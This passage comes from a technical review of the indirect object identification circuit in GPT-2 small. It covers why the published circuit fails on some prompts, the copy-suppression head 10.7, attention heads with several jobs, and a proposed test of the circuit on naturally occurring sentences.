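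To test the object's effect directly, the researchers also ran the model on a version of each sentence that ended in "gave a snack to", saved what the added heads read from the object's position, and inserted it into the extended circuit's run on the original sentence. The attention weights stayed the same, so only the information about the object changed. The circuit switched to the right name on 107 of the 137 prompts. When the researchers repeated the test but held the S-Inhibition heads' output fixed, 68 of those 107 corrections disappeared. This means that most of the object's influence goes through the S-Inhibition heads, but it produced the other 39 corrections by some other route.

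It isn't clear what makes "bone" different from "snack", and Zhang and colleagues say that their test doesn't identify the relevant property of the object. In a comment under the LessWrong post *Some Lessons Learned from Studying Indirect Object*, one of the circuit's discoverers had already suggested that the circuit might vary with the object. Someone could give a bone to a dog, while a kiss makes a person's name more likely. That would explain a lower probability for names in general, but the errors here concern which of two names gets the higher probability.

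The isolated published circuit could hardly have picked this up. In most of the templates the object comes after S2, so the heads that act at S2 can't attend to it, and those at END attend mainly to names. Mean ablation also averages over many objects, which removes the difference between a bone and a snack from every head outside the circuit.

### How the name itself matters

The other missing computation takes place at the IO, "Sara" in the example. Five heads in the first layer (0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.10) write information there, and the MLPs process it further. The result affects the Name Movers' keys, and so how strongly the Name Movers attend to the name from END. Two of the five heads, 0.1 and 0.10, are already in the published circuit as Duplicate Token heads, but only at S2.

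Inserting the extended circuit's keys at the IO into the published circuit reproduced 35 of the 137 errors. Inserting them at either mention of the subject, or at all the remaining positions, reproduced none. The altered keys make the ordinary Name Movers retrieve "Sara" less and the Negative Name Movers retrieve it more, and both changes favour "Courtney". Since 120 and 35 add up to more than 137, at least 18 of the errors must be reproducible by either intervention alone.

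Wang and colleagues hadn't looked for anything like this. They concentrated on the Name Movers' queries because they reasoned that the IO comes early in the sentence, so the keys there probably contain little task-specific information. Their reasoning is partly right, because nothing at "Sara" can depend on whether "Courtney" will occur again later. But a key can make a name harder to retrieve without containing any information about which name is repeated.

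This could help explain why errors cluster on certain names. The post *gpt 2 sometimes fails at ioi* singles out "Lisa" as a name for which GPT-2 small does not do the task, but nobody seems to have checked whether the keys for "Lisa" are the reason.

In both computations, the wrong answer still passes through heads in the published circuit. The S-Inhibition heads and Name Movers work as usual, but their inputs are different and lead to the wrong name. This supports the claim that the same heads matter on these sentences, but it counts against the three-step algorithm, which includes neither the object nor how easily the model retrieves a particular name. Similarly, repairing the circuit for sentences that repeat both names required extra inputs more than new kinds of head.

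The tracing covers only the errors that the extension recovered. Another 56 of the 225 remain unexplained, and a different search might have found another set of heads that reproduced the same errors.

### An audit with a different definition of failure

*Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* looked for internal features that differ between the model's failures and successes, without running a circuit. Its 300 prompts used four sentence forms, 29 names, eight places and eight objects. For each prompt, the researchers recorded the residual stream entering layer 8, averaged it over the last three tokens, and used a sparse autoencoder to break it down into 24,576 features.

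GPT-2 small succeeded on 239 of the 300 prompts, or 79.7%. The researchers describe this as within the range that Wang and colleagues reported, but the two studies measured different things. The audit had the model continue each sentence with its most likely tokens and counted a success only if the first word was exactly the IO's name. Wang and colleagues' 99.3% compares only the two names. If Mary is the IO and the model ranks "the" first, "Mary" second and "John" third, the audit counts a failure and Wang and colleagues count a success. The 61 failures therefore don't show that the model preferred the wrong name 61 times.

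Most of the sentences that GPT-2 small gets wrong have "the keys" as the object. The model failed on 42 of the 45 prompts with that object, but on only 19 of the other 255 (7.5%). With new random samples of prompts, the failure rate for "the keys" stayed between 75% and 93%.

A likely reason is that "the" is a natural next word after "gave the keys to", as in "the keys to the car". The model would then fail the audit's test without confusing the two people. This is a guess, because the audit reports matches with the IO's name, not which words replaced it. Comparing the logits of the two names on the 45 prompts would show whether the model confuses them.

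The statistical search found 146 features that differed significantly between failures and successes after a strict correction for the number of tests. The strongest, feature 17,491, had an average activation of 10.28 on failures and 0.18 on successes. An automatic label describes it as related to cryptographic keys. It was active on 42 failures and three successes, the same counts as for the prompts about keys.

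The researchers at first suspected that this feature disrupted the model's choice of name, but the idea did badly in three checks:

- Removing the feature from the residual stream didn't help. Accuracy on the 45 prompts went from three right answers to two.
- A simple classifier could predict failures just as well from the original 768 numbers as from the 100 strongest features. It scored about 0.93 either way, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.
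- Feature 17,491 came out on top with only one of five random samples of prompts.

They concluded that the effect of "the keys" is real but that the feature only correlates with it. When they left out the prompts about keys, only five features still differed significantly. One of the features that was more active on successes fits the guess about "the". Its label concerns giving or offering something to others, and it responds strongly to "to". If GPT-2 small treats "the keys to" as the start of a phrase such as "the keys to the car", it should be less likely to represent the sentence as describing a gift at that point.

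It is doubtful that "the keys" comes from Wang and colleagues' original lists, as the audit says its objects do. Most of the original templates put "a" before the object, which wouldn't fit a plural, and of the eight objects that uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso drew from the dataset, only "drink" is also in the audit. The audit warns that accuracy figures averaged over the original objects hide this effect, but its result doesn't cast doubt on the 99.3%, given these differences. The result shows how much one ordinary noun can change the model's next word when the sentence comes from outside the original lists.

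## Naturally occurring sentences

Recent studies of IOI, including those by Franco and colleagues and Rai and colleagues, still test the model on sentences built from fixed frames. A natural instance is a passage from existing text, such as a novel or a news story, in which one named person gives or says something to another and the next word is the other person's name. The following passage is invented, but it has several features that are common in real text and absent from the templates:

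> That week Helen had asked about the letters twice. When Anna met Helen outside the bank, where Mr Avery was locking up, Anna took the bundle from her coat and handed it to

The next word is "Helen", but "her" would fit equally well, and "the" could begin a description such as "the older woman". Which name the model ranks higher matters only if it predicts a name rather than one of these alternatives.

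Mr Avery is a third candidate. The three-step algorithm removes "Helen" and "Anna" because both occur twice, and outputs the only name left, "Avery". A rule of avoiding the last subject excludes Anna but leaves both Helen and Avery.

The sentence also lacks cues that the circuit uses on the templates. The position signal depends heavily on the word "and", but no "and" joins the two women's names here. The verb is "handed", and the final "to" comes ten words after the second "Anna", compared with at most six tokens in the templates. English writers also often put the receiver before the object, as in "Anna handed Helen the bundle", so the model has to predict the name straight after the verb. None of the templates uses that order.

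Finally, the opening sentence already suggests who will get the letters. GPT-2 small could predict "Helen" because she asked for them, without detecting that "Anna" occurs twice. A right answer on such a passage is therefore weak evidence that the model used the circuit.

No published paper appears to have run the 26-head circuit, or ablated its heads, on IOI sentences taken from existing text such as OpenWebText, the Pile or books.

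### Single heads in ordinary text

Wang and colleagues looked at head 0.10 on OpenWebText, an open replication of the web pages that GPT-2 trained on. This head had failed their test for detecting duplicates among random tokens. On web text it mostly attends to the current token, but when that token is a repeated name, it attends to the earlier copy. It may therefore respond to repeated names in particular, and a test on random tokens would hardly ever reveal this. The observation comes from reading attention patterns, and the paper gives no numbers for it.

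They measured the other early heads only on repeated random tokens. They checked where each head attends and how much it raises the score of the next token in the repeated sequence. Induction heads 5.5 and 6.9 were among the 20 heads that contributed most to that score. Most of the Name Movers and Backup Name Movers also affected it, and the Negative Name Movers lowered it, so these heads do more than copy or suppress names.

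The most detailed evidence concerns head 10.7, one of the two Negative Name Movers. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, studied it on OpenWebText and concluded that it has one main job, which works as follows:

1. Earlier layers begin to predict a word that already occurs in the text.
2. Head 10.7 attends back to that word.
3. The head lowers the word's score.

After "All's fair in love and", for example, earlier layers favour "love". Head 10.7 lowers the score of "love", which makes "war" more likely. In the Mary and John sentence, the Name Movers favour "Mary", so head 10.7 lowers the score of "Mary". The head therefore works against the right answer on the templates because it generally suppresses copying.

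To measure how much of the head's effect this explains, the researchers removed everything else it does. At each position, they kept only what it wrote about the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was most inclined to predict next. From that, they kept only the part that lowered those tokens' own scores, and replaced the rest with averages. They compared the resulting change in the model's output with the change from ablating all of the head's direct contribution:

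effect explained = 1 − (KL with copy suppression kept) / (KL with the head ablated)

The average was 76.9% over OpenWebText and 88.1% in the 1% of cases where ablating the head had the largest effect. In a sample of the completions where the head helped the model most, 80% met the researchers' criteria for copy suppression.

The 76.9% is weaker evidence than it looks, because parts of the same procedure recover more than 50% for many other heads in the last three layers. When McDougall and colleagues used the model's loss (its prediction error) instead of KL divergence, they explained 82% of the head's average effect but only 45% of the size of its individual effects, because gains and losses partly cancel in the average. They also tried to predict the head's attention from the words the model was about to output. That version explained just 25%, or 61% after they allowed for related words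 and fitted a correction for every token in the vocabulary. Their account of what the head writes is therefore much better than their account of when it attends to a word.

The head also lowers the scores of variants of the word it attends to. When it attended to "keley", the last piece of a split "Berkeley", it lowered the score of the single token "Berkeley". Something similar could happen with names that are split into several tokens.

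In a natural sentence, head 10.7 should lower the logit of whichever name the model is about to copy. If the model is about to predict "her" instead, there may be no name to suppress, and ablating the head may hardly change the choice between Helen and Anna. This result would be consistent with the head's general role, even though the head would contribute almost nothing to IOI on that passage.

McDougall and colleagues also found that head 8.10, an S-Inhibition head, has an unexpected direct effect on the output. On the templates, this head matters because it changes where the Name Movers attend. On OpenWebText, it is the only head in the first nine layers with more than a small direct effect. That effect makes the prediction worse on most tokens but better on average. The published account of the circuit does not include this direct effect.

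### Heads with several jobs

Other work suggests that the circuit's heads have several uses. *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (2024) classifies heads from their weights, without relying on a particular set of sentences. It supports the original labels, classing all three Name Movers as copying names and both Negative Name Movers as suppressing them, but it also finds that each of these five heads implements many other relations between words.

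*How does GPT-2 Predict Acronyms?* (2024) studies how the model builds an acronym from the capital letters of several words. Previous Token heads 2.2 and 4.11 again carry information from one token to the next. Name Mover 9.9 and Backup Name Mover 10.10 attend to the capital letter that comes next in the acronym. This use of the heads is new but unsurprising, because copying the right letter is similar to copying the right name.

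Kissane and colleagues inspected all 144 heads in GPT-2 small by reading the ten autoencoder features most closely associated with each. Judging from those features, they estimate that at least 90% of the heads have several unrelated roles. This matters for any test on real text, where ablating a head removes everything it does, including work unrelated to identifying the indirect object.

*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* adds evidence from GPT-2 medium, again on template prompts. Most of the mover heads, which copy the name in IOI, also copied the colour in the paper's Colored Objects task. The inhibition heads were also active, but they spread their signal over all the candidate colours, so they didn't help the model choose. Both kinds of head therefore aren't specific to IOI, at least in the larger model.

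### Why the usual test does not carry over

None of this shows whether the 26 heads work together on natural sentences, and Wang and colleagues' test can't be repeated there unchanged. Without a template, token 20 may be a verb in one passage and part of a surname in another, so the average activation at that position means little. Averaging over all positions would remove the grammatical information that the original test preserved, and faithfulness scores are sensitive to such changes.

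There is no matching ABC sentence either. In the invented passage, changing the last "Anna" to "Ruth" leaves "Helen" as the only repeated name. The Duplicate Token heads would then mark Helen, who should receive the letters, so the replacement values would contain a misleading signal.

The model may also assign little probability to any name. If it gives 60% to "her" on a natural sentence and 2% to Helen and Anna combined, we can still compute the logit difference between the two names, but which one scores higher hardly affects the output.

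### A corpus test on another task

Researchers have solved some of these problems for subject–verb agreement, the choice between "is" and "are". In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) used templates such as "The guard near the doctors" to find a circuit of 18 neurons and one attention head in Pythia-1B. They then took 80 sentences from WikiText, a corpus of Wikipedia articles, and wrote a counterpart for each that changed only the subject's number. For example, they changed "The origins of Imagism are" to "The origin of Imagism is".

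They aligned the sentences by role, so that the circuit's parts acted at the subject and at the position before the verb, wherever those fell. Instead of ablating everything outside the circuit, they intervened on the circuit itself:

| Intervention on the circuit | Templates | WikiText |
|---|---|---|
| Mean ablation: share of the preference for the right verb removed | 78% | 73% |
| Values from the counterpart: share of the full change in preference reproduced | 83% | 82% |

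The circuit carried over to real text almost unchanged, but most of the WikiText examples begin with "The", a noun and a preposition, much like the templates. The same circuit failed when an adverb came before the verb, as in "The guard near the doctors often". How demanding a corpus test is therefore depends on how varied its sentences are.

*On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering* (2025) is a weaker precedent. It found circuits on purpose-built questions and ablated them on three existing question sets, and accuracy fell sharply on all three. This supports the claim that the same heads matter on both kinds of questions for that task, but it doesn't test whether the circuits alone can answer the questions.

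### Building a test for IOI

A corpus test of the published circuit could proceed in seven steps:

1. Search a corpus for passages in which a named person gives, sends or says something "to" another, and the next word is the other person's name.
2. Check each passage by hand, and mark every mention of the two people and the final "to".
3. Run GPT-2 small on the unaltered passages and report its answers.
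4. Make versions of each passage with other names.
5. Swap the outputs of the circuit's heads between two versions, leaving the rest of the model intact.
6. Run the circuit alone, with the remaining heads set to averages over versions of the same passage.
7. Do the same with the original templates.

The filter in step 1 biases the sample, because writers tend to use a name where a pronoun would be unclear. Passages that continue with a name therefore probably contain more competing names than passages that continue with "her". A separate sample with pronouns as the next word would show how often a choice between names arises at all. Text published after GPT-2's release in 2019 would be safer than OpenWebText, since the model may have memorised parts of its training data. For a first test, the names should be single tokens with a space before them. GPT-2 treats that space as part of the token,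 so the same name after an opening quotation mark doesn't exactly match its other mentions.

In step 3, the report should give the logit difference between IO and S so that the results can be compared with earlier work. That measure doesn't include Mr Avery, so the report should also compare the IO with the highest-scoring other name in the passage and give the total probability of all the names. It should keep the passages that the model gets wrong and report their results separately.

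For step 4, these versions of the invented passage would serve different purposes:

| Version | First sentence | Meeting | Last subject | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Helen | Anna met Helen | Anna | Helen |
| Names exchanged | Anna | Helen met Anna | Helen | Anna |
| Last subject changed | Helen | Anna met Helen | Helen | Anna |
| Every mention different | Ruth | Sarah met Emma | Laura | none |

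Exchanging the names throughout controls for the model's general tendency to predict some names more than others. If the model always gives "Helen" a slightly higher logit, this raises the logit difference in the original and lowers it in the exchanged version, so the average of the two is unaffected.

We can test what GPT-2 small's answer depends on by changing only the last subject. If the model still prefers "Helen" after "Helen took the bundle from her coat and handed it to", its answer probably depends more on the first sentence, or on how often her name occurs, than on who is giving. We can learn little about the circuit from such passages.

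Where the preference does reverse, step 5 can measure how much of the reversal passes through the circuit. Let D be the score of "Helen" minus the score of "Anna". Then

share = (D original − D after the swap) / (D original − D with the last subject changed)

If the original scores 2.0, the changed version −1.6 and the original with swapped heads −0.7, the share is 2.7 / 3.6, or 75%. As a benchmark, Wang and colleagues inverted both signals from the four S-Inhibition heads on the templates, which took the logit difference from 3.55 to −3.16. If changing the last subject of a template sentence takes it to about −3.55, those four heads account for roughly 95% of the reversal. A much lower share on natural instances would suggest that the model uses other routes there.

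The version with a different name at every mention takes the place of the missing ABC sentence. Only the names change and each is one token long, so its tokens line up with the original. A researcher can generate as many such versions as the averages in step 6 require, in effect using each passage as its own template. These versions are slightly incoherent stories about several unrelated people, which may push the model away from its normal states, so it would be sensible to try a second set of replacement values as well. Researchers would need methods for circuits of variable length only to combine results across passages.

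Both interventions should cover groups of heads, because backup heads can hide the effect of a single one. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) ablated single heads in Pythia-1B on a million tokens of the Pile and found that later parts of the model often made up for much, but not all, of the loss. When McDougall and colleagues ablated the Name Movers on IOI, they found that 39% of the compensation came from the Negative Name Movers, because those heads then had less to suppress. Intervening on random groups of heads from the same layers, at the same positions, would provide a baseline.

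Labeling the passages by their features would help explain a failure. Useful features include whether "and" joins the names, whether the IO occurs more than once, whether a third name intervenes, and how far the last subject is from the final "to". Comparing groups of passages this way requires a fairly large sample. If logit differences have a standard deviation of 2, somewhat above the 1.4 estimated for the templates, the standard error of the mean is 0.1 for 400 passages but almost 0.3 for a group of 50.
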